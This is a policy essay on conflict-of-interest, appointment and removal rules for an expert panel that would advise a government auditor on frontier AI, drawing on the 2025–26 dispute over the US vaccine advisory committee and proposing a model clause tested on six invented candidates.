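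### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its votes have direct financial consequences because they decide which vaccines most private health plans must provide free. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members in June 2025, citing their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender), an article sympathetic to him. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), a Reuters report, describes him as an anti-vaccine activist.

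His supporters have added a different complaint. Siri, in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, argues that the former members cared almost only about promoting vaccines and little about their safety. He considers the new committee more balanced, since some of its members shared the old enthusiasm and others had doubts. This is an objection to the members' opinions, and it would apply equally to someone who had never taken money from a drug company. A minister may reasonably appoint some new members to widen the range of views on a committee, but that does not show that the old ones were corrupt.

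The financial charge needs evidence about each member. An official would have to show which company paid the member, how much, when the payments stopped and whether the committee had voted on that company's products. One member might have run a company's vaccine trial last year while another gave a paid lecture a decade ago, and dismissing all 17 treats them alike. The government also had a milder remedy under section 208, which normally bars a member with shares in a vaccine maker from advising on that company's product unless she gets a waiver. Removing everyone on financial grounds would make sense only if conflicts were so common that recusals left too few people to vote.

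Kennedy appointed 13 new members between June 2025 and January 2026, including Retsef Levi, who led the committee's work on COVID-19 vaccines. The new committee voted on COVID-19 shots and on flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, and in December 2025 it weakened the recommendation for hepatitis B vaccination. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 to 11, according to *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* by Malone, a critic of the court ruling that followed.

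### The lawsuit over the new members

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued Kennedy in 2025, and they later extended the case to the new committee. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Court Rejects HHS's Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit* (2026), they wanted Kennedy to form another committee in good faith, with all new members. They did not ask the court to reinstate the 17. The case was therefore about the replacements, and it mattered little whether his charge against the old members was true.

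On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended all 13 appointments to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the votes those members had taken and the new childhood immunization schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports that he found the appointments had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Siri said Murphy concluded that the committee lacked a fair balance of views and its members lacked the right credentials. Levi objected that a judge was not qualified to assess them. Siri blamed the government's lawyers, who had not even submitted the members' CVs.

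The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer Matthew Zorn argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because any new appointments might also end up in court. The appeal judges had doubts about Murphy's order. One said he could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Malone and Malone, who oppose the order, write in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* that Murphy had relied on a power to postpone agency actions, even though the appointments had already taken effect. Chief Judge David Barron also asked "who's it hurt?" and pressed the medical groups on how an improperly chosen committee injured them.

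The appeal was still pending in mid-November. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* reports that the CDC had asked for nominations on 30 October and that the next meeting was set for late February 2027. If the committee meets then, it will have gone 14 months without a meeting. The gap already affects patients. Moderna's new flu vaccine was approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but insurers don't have to cover it for those under 65 without the committee's recommendation, as Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* reports that experts who spoke to the Guardian thought nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing members through the proper procedure.

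Kennedy's allies have also accused the paediatricians of a conflict of interest. *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender) reports that the academy receives money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. It is fair to disclose this funding, but it doesn't affect whether the appointments were legal.

### How a vague rule helps an official choose whom to remove

Kennedy probably did not need a conflict of interest to dismiss anyone, since the appointing authority can usually remove advisory committee members at will. The financial charge helped him justify the dismissals to the public more than it gave him legal grounds for them.

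The definition of "conflict of interest" matters much more under a statute that allows removal only for cause. If a conflict of interest is one of the causes and the statute does not define it, the statute protects members very little. Suppose an AI panel has nine members and its statute forbids "ties to the AI industry". Six members have retirement funds that hold Microsoft shares, two have former students at OpenAI, and one once accepted free computing time. All nine arguably break the rule. An official who enforces it only against the two members he finds most troublesome can claim to be protecting the panel's independence, and can point to a real tie for each of them.

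Officials of both parties have replaced many advisers at once. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone defend Kennedy by pointing out that President Biden's EPA head removed the members of two major science committees in 2021, and that the Trump administration removed their successors in 2025. Two of the advisers removed in 2021 sued, calling the removals an unlawful purge, but the Malones report that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected their claims in *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). This history makes it harder to argue that Kennedy's action was unprecedented, but it is also a good reason to protect a panel whose advice an auditor will need under several administrations.

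The requirement of fair balance is a weak defence against such purges. Cote noted that appeals courts disagree about whether judges can enforce it. In the vaccine case, it led a court to suspend the new members, but only after they had served for months, and it did not help the people they had replaced.

### Protecting members from removal

Fixed terms alone are not enough to protect panel members from removal. EPA's members had fixed terms, and Cote held that EPA had to consider the plans they had made around those terms, but that the terms gave them no enforceable right to stay. The panel's statute has to state that members keep their seats until their terms end unless the appointing authority proves one of the listed causes. If a third of the terms end each year, a new Comptroller General can still change the panel's direction, but only gradually.

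The causes for removal should describe facts that an outsider could check. "Received more than $5,000 from a frontier developer since appointment" is much harder to abuse than "has a conflict of interest". Leaking confidential material should also be a cause, alongside neglect of duty and false declarations. A member who inherits shares should have perhaps 60 days to sell them. If the appointing authority tightens the rules, the new rules should apply only to later appointments. That would have protected Adams, who had broken none of the rules in force when he joined.

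The appointing authority should also have to publish written findings before removing anyone. The findings should state the exact tie, the evidence for it, why recusal would not be enough, and how the removal would affect the panel's mix of expertise. Most of these requirements come from the courts' objections to EPA's directive. The findings should also state whether other members have similar ties and, if so, why they may stay. An official who wanted to dismiss 17 people would have to justify each removal separately, which would make weak cases easy to spot. The statute should let members resign quietly instead, because some may not want their finances discussed in public.

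Someone outside the office then needs to review the findings. The Office of Government Ethics could do this for a panel in the executive branch. Under the 2016 instructions, GAO was supposed to check EPA's policy, but it could hardly judge its own panel neutrally, and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, appoints its inspector general. A retired judge could decide such cases within 30 days. Meanwhile, the member would keep her seat but stay out of matters involving the disputed tie. If she was accused of leaking a developer's secrets, the auditor should be able to cut off her access to confidential papers at once.

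If the reviewer gets it wrong, the removed member should be able to sue for her seat. Losing her post is an obvious injury, so her suit would avoid much of the trouble in the vaccine case, where judges asked how the medical groups had been hurt. The statute should authorize the court to reinstate her, since neither the EPA nor the vaccine litigation got anyone reinstated. It should also let the remaining members keep working during the case, so that a dispute over one seat does not leave the auditor without advice for a year.

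These protections would also cover a bad panel. If the first Comptroller General to make appointments filled every seat with admirers of the industry, none of whom had a barred tie, a successor could not remove them. Pruitt and Kennedy both claimed to have inherited a panel of this kind, and a future official who makes that claim may be right. With three-year staggered terms, replacing a majority of the panel would take up to two years. That is a long time in AI, but any power to replace members faster could also be used against a good panel.

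## How many AI experts a strict rule would leave

A precisely worded rule is hard to abuse, but it can still exclude too many people. Barring everyone who recently worked for a frontier developer or took its money might leave too few candidates who understand the models. Going by current figures, thousands of AI researchers appear to have no such ties, but very few of them may work in the specialities an auditor most needs.

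### Where AI researchers work

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked academic papers to US employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. A strict rule would not exclude all of that 68%, because the study counts any employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals and banks. However, the share may now be higher, since the figure predates ChatGPT and the hiring that followed it.

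A second study, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), used the online career profiles of 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates who worked for one of six big technology firms three years after graduating rose from 5% to 11%, which still left almost nine in ten working elsewhere. The six firms include Apple and IBM but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

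Those firms hire selectively, though. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The researchers who remain outside the firms may therefore be less accomplished on average. People who join the firms also publish much less afterwards, so a statute that requires recent publications could exclude former employees even after their look-back period has ended.

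Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the most recent figures, which cover new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 288 of them joined companies, 145 went to universities and nine went into government. The companies' share was 65%, down from 77% in 2022, and most of the growth since then has gone to universities. These figures include companies of every kind and record only first jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 3.4% of academic AI researchers were leaving for industry each year by the early 2020s, and that most of them stayed there.

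Stanford HAI also counts about 4,200 tenure-track staff in computing and information departments in the two countries. Few of them have the right experience for a nine-member panel. Suppose that a quarter work on AI, and that one in 20 of those has tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. That leaves about 53 specialists. If half of them have taken no money from developers in recent years, and a third of those are willing to serve, about nine candidates remain for the panel's seats in this speciality. But people who test advanced models are probably more likely than other researchers to have dealt with developers. If only a fifth have taken no money from them, the same calculation leaves three or four candidates.

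These fractions are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on how common industry ties are among a few dozen people, which none of these studies measured. A nine-member panel might need only two or three such specialists, since it would also want experts in audit, computer security and biology, but there would be almost no choice of whom to appoint.

The EU's experience is more encouraging. More than 1,000 people reportedly applied for the sixty seats on its panel, even though its rules exclude current employees of AI providers. But the EU has no look-back period and rarely excludes grant holders, so its panel does not show how many people a stricter rule would leave. Someone could estimate this from the members' published declarations.

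Limits on the jobs members may take after leaving the panel could shrink the pool further. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities, according to Akcigit and colleagues (both in 2015 dollars). With a gap that large, a two-year ban on joining a developer could cost a member about $3 million. Most academics will never be offered that much, but some of the most sought-after candidates might.

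### Company money in universities

A funding bar also affects people who have never worked for a company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined who funded papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The 10% is a minimum because it counts only funding mentioned in the papers' acknowledgements. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the most influential AI conferences.

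Those figures count papers, not the researchers a funding bar would exclude. If every paper had an independent 10% chance of company funding, a researcher with ten papers would have a 65% chance of at least one funded paper. Company money probably clusters in certain laboratories, so the true share of researchers with company funding would be lower than this calculation suggests, but it could still be well above 10%.

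Ties look more common in studies that consider researchers' wider finances. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. In the US data, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–21, up from 9.9% in 2001–16. These figures leave out most consultancy work because companies report those fees on a different tax form.

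Computing power is harder for academics to do without. A 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented industry's growing dominance of AI research, as Akcigit and colleagues note. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI could identify none from a university. Academics can get time on larger machines through cloud grants, joint projects with companies or their students' internships, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US government workshop.

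Many of the awards come from developers. *After the Award* (2026) analysed ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Two others, at the University of Toronto and Stanford University, award credits for Anthropic's Claude and Google's cloud, so a professor there could depend on a developer's product without applying to the developer. Researchers who study company influence may also receive such support. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, discloses that its authors received the kind of OpenAI credits it analyses.

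Perhaps most academics don't use credits at all. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports a 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers, 85% of whom had no budget for cloud computing. Respondents typically relied on their own institutions' machines. The sample was small, and most respondents were PhD students who had seen the survey on social media or heard about it from colleagues. A typical respondent could use four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) for days at a time, far too little to train anything like a frontier model. A bar on credits might therefore exclude few academics overall but many of those whose work is closest to the panel's.

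A funding bar could exclude fewer experts by ignoring small awards, such as $2,000 of computing credits for a class project, and by letting candidates give up larger ones when they join the panel. Public computing programmes could replace the lost credits, although *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* questions whether such programmes will reach researchers at poorer institutions.

### What outsiders cannot easily learn

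A panel without former insiders would also lack some knowledge that researchers cannot get from published work. Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly withhold the training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts of the most capable models. Outsiders rarely learn which safety tests a company abandoned, how a model behaved before the company added safeguards, or what its unreleased models can do.

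Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, argues that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, the latest testing methods and developers' own talent. Khan says the US government has none of these but could acquire them and evaluate models itself, although asking developers to help design the tests would be quicker. Khan also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". A panel with no inside knowledge could be vulnerable in the same way, because it might have to accept a company's account of how its models work.

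Some of this knowledge is in documents, which the government can demand. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with a possible extension of 30 more. It could learn these things without putting a developer's employee on a panel. GAO would need a similar power and enough time to use it.

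An auditor cannot tell from documents alone what is missing from them. A former employee might know that her team ran a second version of a test and shelved the results. The auditor could hire her for a few weeks, under a duty of secrecy, to explain how the company works and which records to request. The panel would benefit from her knowledge without giving her a vote or showing her competitors' secrets. The statute would have to override any confidentiality agreement that stopped her from talking to the auditor.

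A witness can only partly replace a member. She answers the questions that members think to ask, and members who have never worked inside a developer may not notice when an answer is evasive. She will also be absent when the panel debates the wording of its draft. The auditor could reduce these problems by keeping two or three former insiders from different companies on call until the report is finished.

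Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left a developer three years ago may know little about how it trains models now, so a panel with a three-year look-back gets less expertise from her than her CV suggests. Where members' inside experience is essential, a one-year look-back with a strict rule on owning shares might work better. Otherwise, the panel could keep the longer period and get current information from witnesses.

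### How government AI institutes handle industry ties

Britain's AI institute managed its first chair's industry ties instead of excluding him. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, began in June 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had shares in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) announced that he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

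According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as in Faculty, a company outside the taskforce's scope. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. The department and Hogarth based the sales on the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in price, whether or not the taskforce's work caused it. If a holding was worth £100,000 that month and £400,000 when he sold it, he would have received only £100,000.

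Hogarth also remained a partner in Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about investing in companies directly within the institute's scope, to withdraw from government purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest, and to keep official information from his outside businesses. Such promises are harder for outsiders to check than a sale of shares, which leaves a record. The arrangement let the government keep an adviser who knew the industry, but it relied heavily on his discretion.

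The public learned all this in stages. In October 2023, the department's most senior official replied to a House of Lords committee's questions about Hogarth's conflicts. She said that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private (Munby, 2023). She was still putting measures in place for his holdings, although the government had said four months earlier that they would apply from the start of his role. An auditor's panel should publish such terms on the day it appoints a member. If a member needs time to sell a holding, they should stay out of related work until the sale is complete.

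By October 2023, the taskforce's researchers had 150 years of frontier AI research experience between them, according to Hogarth's progress report (2023). Munby told the Lords that all appointments followed the department's normal conflict policy, and that its usual rules on later jobs would apply to the appointees. The taskforce could therefore recruit specialists quickly, with no special bar on people from industry. This does not show how many of the researchers would have passed a strict rule.

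In April 2026, the US Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, the new director of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with Chris Fall. The centre tests advanced AI models, and Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that an official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. *Third AI leader out in a year*, from Straight Arrow News, reported that the administration had pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Fall did not stay long either, and in August Khanna (2026) complained in a congressional letter that the centre had no permanent director.

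If Burns's past employment was the reason, the department could have learned of it before choosing him. A published look-back rule would have settled his eligibility before anyone offered him the job, either by barring him or by letting him serve once he had sold any shares. Section 208 would not have done so, because past employment alone does not trigger it.

Officials who review panel members' conflicts of interest can have conflicts themselves. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes former policymakers who went on to work for AI companies and public officials who own shares in companies they regulate. Anyone who reviews panel members' declarations should therefore publish their own.

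### Shares, employers and charities

Shares are often the hardest tie for a former employee to end, because staff of a private company may be unable to sell when they want to. Hogarth's arrangement for Stability AI suggests that a member could instead keep the shares but give up any profit. If she gives up only the increase in value since her appointment, she cannot gain from a favourable report, but she can still lose money if a harsh one damages the company. To remove both incentives, she would have to transfer the whole holding or agree a fixed price with a buyer at the start.

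People who work for evaluation organisations may depend on developers indirectly. A nonprofit can afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%, and its staff know this. Fixed fees for reviewers would not remove this dependence. A statute could bar employees of organisations that get more than, say, a tenth of their income from developers. Employees of other evaluation organisations could serve but withdraw from cases about their employer's clients.

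Researchers can also depend on a developer that doesn't pay them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies control the data scientists need to study their products and provide much of the field's funding. A researcher with special permission to study a chatbot's conversations may hesitate to criticise the company that could withdraw that permission. Declaration forms should cover special access to data and unreleased models as well as money.

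Conflicts of interest are harder to judge when the money comes through a charity. Suppose an early investor in a developer gives part of his fortune to a foundation that funds AI safety research. A professor who relies on the foundation's grants has never taken money from the developer, but her future funding may depend on the developer's share price. Her judgement may be unaffected, and the donor may even want strict regulation that would lower the value of his shares. A statute that excluded everyone funded by such donors could rule out many of the safety researchers who have deliberately avoided working for developers.

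Disclosure is probably enough for most charitable grants. The statute could reserve exclusion for candidates who get much of their funding from a foundation controlled by a developer, its founder or a large shareholder. Candidates should name the original donor in their declaration if they know who it is, because a foundation's name may reveal nothing about its shareholdings.

Published papers do not reliably disclose ties to industry, so a panel that recruits from philosophy, law or economics will have to ask candidates directly. Some philosophy journals already ask authors to disclose these ties, and more than 150 people have signed an open letter urging journals to require it, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a blog post about the letter.

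### Campaigners for and against AI

A statute must also decide how to treat strong public commitments. UK appointees have to declare non-financial interests, including those of close relatives. Another DSIT register lists an appointee's relative who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, and had worked at the department on secondment. The EU's form for panel members also covers positions in which they defended an opinion on AI. Under both systems, these interests are disclosed but don't automatically exclude anyone.

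Campaigning can affect judgement much as money does. One candidate for a panel might have led a campaign to ban superintelligence, while another might have spent years telling legislators that fears of it are absurd. If a safety test gives an ambiguous result, the first may see it as a warning and the second as a false alarm, and either would find it embarrassing to change sides. Recusal would not help much, because their views concern the whole field rather than one company.

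A strict financial rule may also shift the balance of opinion on the panel. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are probably less likely to work for a developer, so excluding recent employees would tend to remove more optimists than pessimists. There are exceptions, such as developers' employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Still, developers could fairly complain if the statute barred their staff but let full-time campaigners against them vote.

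Treating opinions as conflicts of interest, however, would be a mistake. Anyone who has studied AI risk for ten years has probably reached some conclusions and published them. Like a vague rule on industry ties, a rule against "strong views on AI" would let an official remove almost any member. It would also favour candidates who had kept quiet, including some with equally strong views.

A workable rule would instead be based on people's roles. A candidate who had signed an open letter, published an argument or testified to Congress would still be eligible, but one with a current paid job at an organisation that lobbies on AI law would not, whether the organisation wanted a ban or fewer regulations. Such a job is a financial tie as well as a commitment, since a group that exists to stop superintelligence is unlikely to keep paying a campaigner who decides that superintelligence is safe, and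 a chipmakers' trade association is just as unlikely to keep a lobbyist who comes to favour a ban.

This rule would exclude some knowledgeable people at nonprofits that both research AI and lobby. The statute could let them take unpaid leave while they serve, but someone who expects to return would still have a reason to please her employer. Resigning would be a better solution, but few people would do that for ten days' work a year. The auditor could instead hear from them as witnesses, on the same terms as experts from the developers.

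Members could also agree not to lobby on AI bills during their terms. MACPAC, the Medicaid commission, already bars its members from working for political campaigns. An AI panel's rule should still let members publish research and answer questions from Congress, because Congress would have chosen them to give independent advice.

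## The rules compared, and a model clause tested on six candidates

The rules for choosing members vary widely between panels:

| Panel | Appointed by | Candidates come from | Expertise required | Current ties barred | Look-back period | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI panel | European Commission | Open call | One of eight AI fields | Job or contract with an AI provider | None | None for most grants |
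| UN AI panel | Member states | Secretary-General's shortlist | AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| MedPAC | Comptroller General | Public nominations | Health finance, medicine and related fields | None, but Medicare providers cannot be a majority | None | None |
| Nuclear waste board | President | National Academy of Sciences | Eminence in science or engineering | Job at the Energy Department, its laboratories or its waste contractors | None | None |
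| FDA drug committees | FDA | Referrals and applications | The committee's medical field | Most jobs at regulated companies, since 2025 | None | None |
| EPA committees, 2017–20 | EPA | Varied | Varied | None beyond general federal law | None | EPA grants, except to state, tribal and local agencies |

The rules for sitting members are often thinner, and several panels rely on section 208, the federal criminal law on conflicts of interest:

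| Panel | Declarations | Recusal | Waiver | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI panel | Public | Officials decide | No formal waiver, but officials can accept a conflict with restrictions | Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions |
| UN AI panel | None public by July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| MedPAC | Public | No rule in its statute | No rule in its statute | No rule in its statute |
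| Nuclear waste board | No rule in its founding section | Section 208 | Section 208 | President, with no stated grounds |
| FDA drug committees | Confidential form | FDA decides | Public, normally 15 days before the meeting | Usually at will |
| EPA committees, 2017–20 | Filed with EPA | Publicly recorded | Section 208 | Usually at will |

The tables leave out the panels in the AI bills because neither the Sanders and Casar summary nor the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules for panel members.

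None of the panels with known rules excludes anyone for a past job. A two-year look-back may be sensible, but these panels don't show how one works in practice. EPA has the only funding bar, but the U.S. Code rule on significant financial relationships for the defense nuclear board is a better precedent. When a bar applies also matters. The EU's lasts for the whole term, while the waste board's applies only at nomination.

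Companies can sometimes suggest members. The US Code section on FDA's committees requires the agency to ask for referrals at least every 180 days from a range of groups, including product developers. This does little harm if FDA ignores poor suggestions, but outsiders should be able to see who suggested each member. Another safeguard is to divide the appointments. The Comptroller General helps to appoint the health technology committee, but the health secretary and congressional leaders choose 11 of its members, according to GAO. This limits any one official's favouritism but gives party leaders a say.

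A comptroller's panel needs outside checks on both nominations and dismissals. The waste board has one only on nominations, and the EU and FDA panels have none on either.

### A model clause

The following clause would create a nine-member panel to advise a comptroller. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, but no study shows they are the right ones.

1. The Comptroller appoints nine members to staggered three-year terms and chooses each from at least two people nominated by an academy of sciences. Three members must have tested advanced AI models in the past five years. Two must be experts in computer security, two in the safety of other hazardous technologies, one in biology and one in auditing.
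2. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or any company that controls it or that it controls.
3. Nobody may join the panel within two years of working for a frontier developer or taking fees from one. Members may not do either during their term or for a year afterwards. Nobody may take or keep a seat while negotiating for a job with a developer.
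4. Members may not own shares or options in a frontier developer, except through a diversified fund. A new member must agree to sell them at a price fixed no later than the day of appointment. A member who inherits shares has 60 days to sell.
5. Nobody may serve while frontier developers supply more than a tenth of the yearly income of her employer or, at a university, of her research group. Computing credits count at the price other customers pay. A foundation's money counts as a developer's if a developer or its founder controls the foundation, or if shares in developers make up more than a tenth of its assets.
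6. Members publish a declaration covering the past five years. It lists jobs, fees, shares, research support and special access to models, including those of their employers and close family. They update it within ten days of a change.
7. A member who still has a financial tie to a developer, directly or through her employer, research group or close family, sees no papers on that developer's cases and takes no part in them. On questions that affect all developers, she may speak but not vote. Nobody may judge her own past work.
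8. The Comptroller may waive item 7 for one matter if the panel cannot otherwise get essential expertise, but never to let a member judge her own work. The Comptroller must publish the size of the interest and the reasons 15 days before the meeting. No waiver can lift items 3 to 5.
9. The panel needs six members present who may vote on the matter, and a majority of them decides. Without a quorum, members may publish individual opinions.
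10. The Comptroller may remove a member only for breaking these rules, leaking confidential material or neglecting her duties. An outside reviewer must first uphold published findings.

Item 2 uses the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not its wording. That bill would let an official raise the threshold by regulation. If the panel's statute referred to the bill's definition, a higher threshold could drop some developers from the list, and people who worked for them would become eligible for the panel without anyone having considered that effect. The bill's definition of an "affiliate" also mentions only companies linked through an intermediary, so on a literal reading it leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly.

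A lower threshold would cover more companies and so exclude more people. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in item 2, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The FRONTIER Act may change. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it in November, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state AI laws less strict than the bill. The July text would probably prevent a state from making developers open their records to its comptroller's panel, but her version might allow it.

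The waiver test in item 8 follows an older rule for FDA's drug committees. Under that rule, a member could not vote if she or her immediate family might gain financially from the advice (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The health secretary could waive this, with public disclosure, if the member's expertise was essential to the committee, but not where her own scientific work was involved.

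Item 8 is stricter than FDA's current rule on publication. When FDA learns of an interest less than 30 days before a meeting, it can publish the waiver as late as the day of the meeting. That leaves no time for anyone to object, so the model clause would bar a member from taking part if the tie is discovered too late to give 15 days' notice.

### Six candidates

All six candidates are invented, as are their finances.

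The first candidate is an engineer who left a frontier developer 18 months ago and still owns $400,000 of its shares. Item 3 keeps her off the panel for another six months, and item 4 then requires her to sell. If the company restricts sales, she could sign a contract to sell the shares later at a price fixed now. Once on the panel, she still could not judge tests she had helped build.

The panel can question her as a witness in the meantime. Under the European Commission's regulation, the chair of the EU panel can arrange a hearing with stakeholders if three members ask for one, and the public can see who took part and what the hearing concluded. The U.S. Code requires MedPAC to let any interested party submit information. A comptroller's panel could both hold hearings and accept submissions.

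The second candidate is a professor whose laboratory receives $800,000 a year, including $120,000 in computing credits from one developer. The credits are 15% of the laboratory's income, so item 5 excludes her. If she cut them to $60,000 and did not replace them, the developer's share would fall to about 8%. She could then serve but would have to stay out of that developer's cases. Valuing credits at the developer's prices is a weakness in the clause. If the developer halved its prices, the same computing time would be worth $60,000 and she would qualify, even though her laboratory would depend on the company as much as before.

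The third candidate is an evaluator at a nonprofit that tests AI models and gets 8% of its income from two developers. She worked for another developer until three years ago. She can serve, but she must withdraw from cases about the two developers that pay her employer. When the panel discusses what tests every developer should run, she can explain how the tests work but cannot vote. Her employer could get more work if the panel recommends more outside testing, which might make her too strict.

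The fourth is a researcher who gets 40% of her laboratory's income from a charity with $1 billion in assets, including $30 million of shares in a frontier developer. The shares are 3% of the charity's assets and no developer or founder controls it, so its grants do not count as a developer's money. She names the charity in her declaration and can vote on everything.

If the shares quintupled in value while the charity's other assets stayed the same, they would make up about 13% of the total and she would have to leave the panel, although neither she nor the charity had done anything. The clause should therefore test a foundation's assets only when a member is appointed or reappointed. Members would then not lose their seats suddenly, but a researcher could serve for up to three years while her funding depended increasingly on AI companies.

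The fifth candidate is a government scientist who is negotiating a job with a developer. She has never worked for a developer or taken money from one, but she has a strong reason not to offend her prospective employer. Item 3 excludes her until she ends the talks, and a member who served a full term could not join the company until a year after leaving the panel. The Comptroller may not learn of the talks unless she declares them. If she hides them and they come out later, the breach is grounds for removal, but she may already have voted several times.

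The sixth candidate is a nuclear safety engineer with no AI ties. She meets every independence requirement and can take one of the seats for experts on other hazardous technologies. She knows how to judge whether evidence supports a claim that a system is safe, and she has probably seen companies make such claims too confidently. But she may not recognise when a developer has made little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Nine people like her could still miss a bad test, so item 1 reserves three seats for people who have tested models.

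The length of the look-back changes the outcome for only two of the six:

| Candidate | No look-back | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with shares | Eligible once she agrees to sell | Must wait six months, then sell | Must wait three and a half years, then sell |
| Professor with computing credits | Must cut the credits | Must cut the credits | Must cut the credits |
| Evaluator | Eligible, with recusals | Eligible, with recusals | Must wait two years |
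| Charity-funded researcher | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Government scientist | Must end the job talks | Must end the job talks | Must end the job talks |
| Nuclear safety engineer | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The two candidates whose eligibility depends on the length of the period are also the only two who have worked inside a developer. A five-year period would exclude both for now, and the panel would have to get its inside knowledge from witnesses. A two-year period is a compromise that would admit the evaluator now and the engineer soon, while her knowledge is still fairly recent. This result depends on the details of these six candidates, so real candidates may divide differently.

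### How often six members can vote

Item 9 requires six of the nine members, so the panel can act only when no more than three have withdrawn. Suppose each member has the same chance, p, of having to withdraw from a given matter, and that one member's withdrawal makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that exactly k of the nine withdraw is then C(9,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Adding the results for zero, one, two and three withdrawals gives the chance of a quorum:

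| Members who withdraw | If each has a 30% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 38.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 38.7% |
| Two | 26.7% | 17.2% |
| Three | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Quorum exists | About 73% | About 99% |

At 30%, a panel that considers ten matters a year would lack a quorum for almost three of them on average. A single vacancy, leaving eight members and the same quorum of six, would cut the chance of a quorum from 73% to 55%. At 10%, the same vacancy would cut it only from 99% to 96%.

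FDA's record suggests that 30% is high. Recusals removed about one in 20 people invited to its drug committees, and perhaps one in ten for the cancer committee. But those committees review products from many companies, while an AI panel would deal with the same few developers repeatedly.

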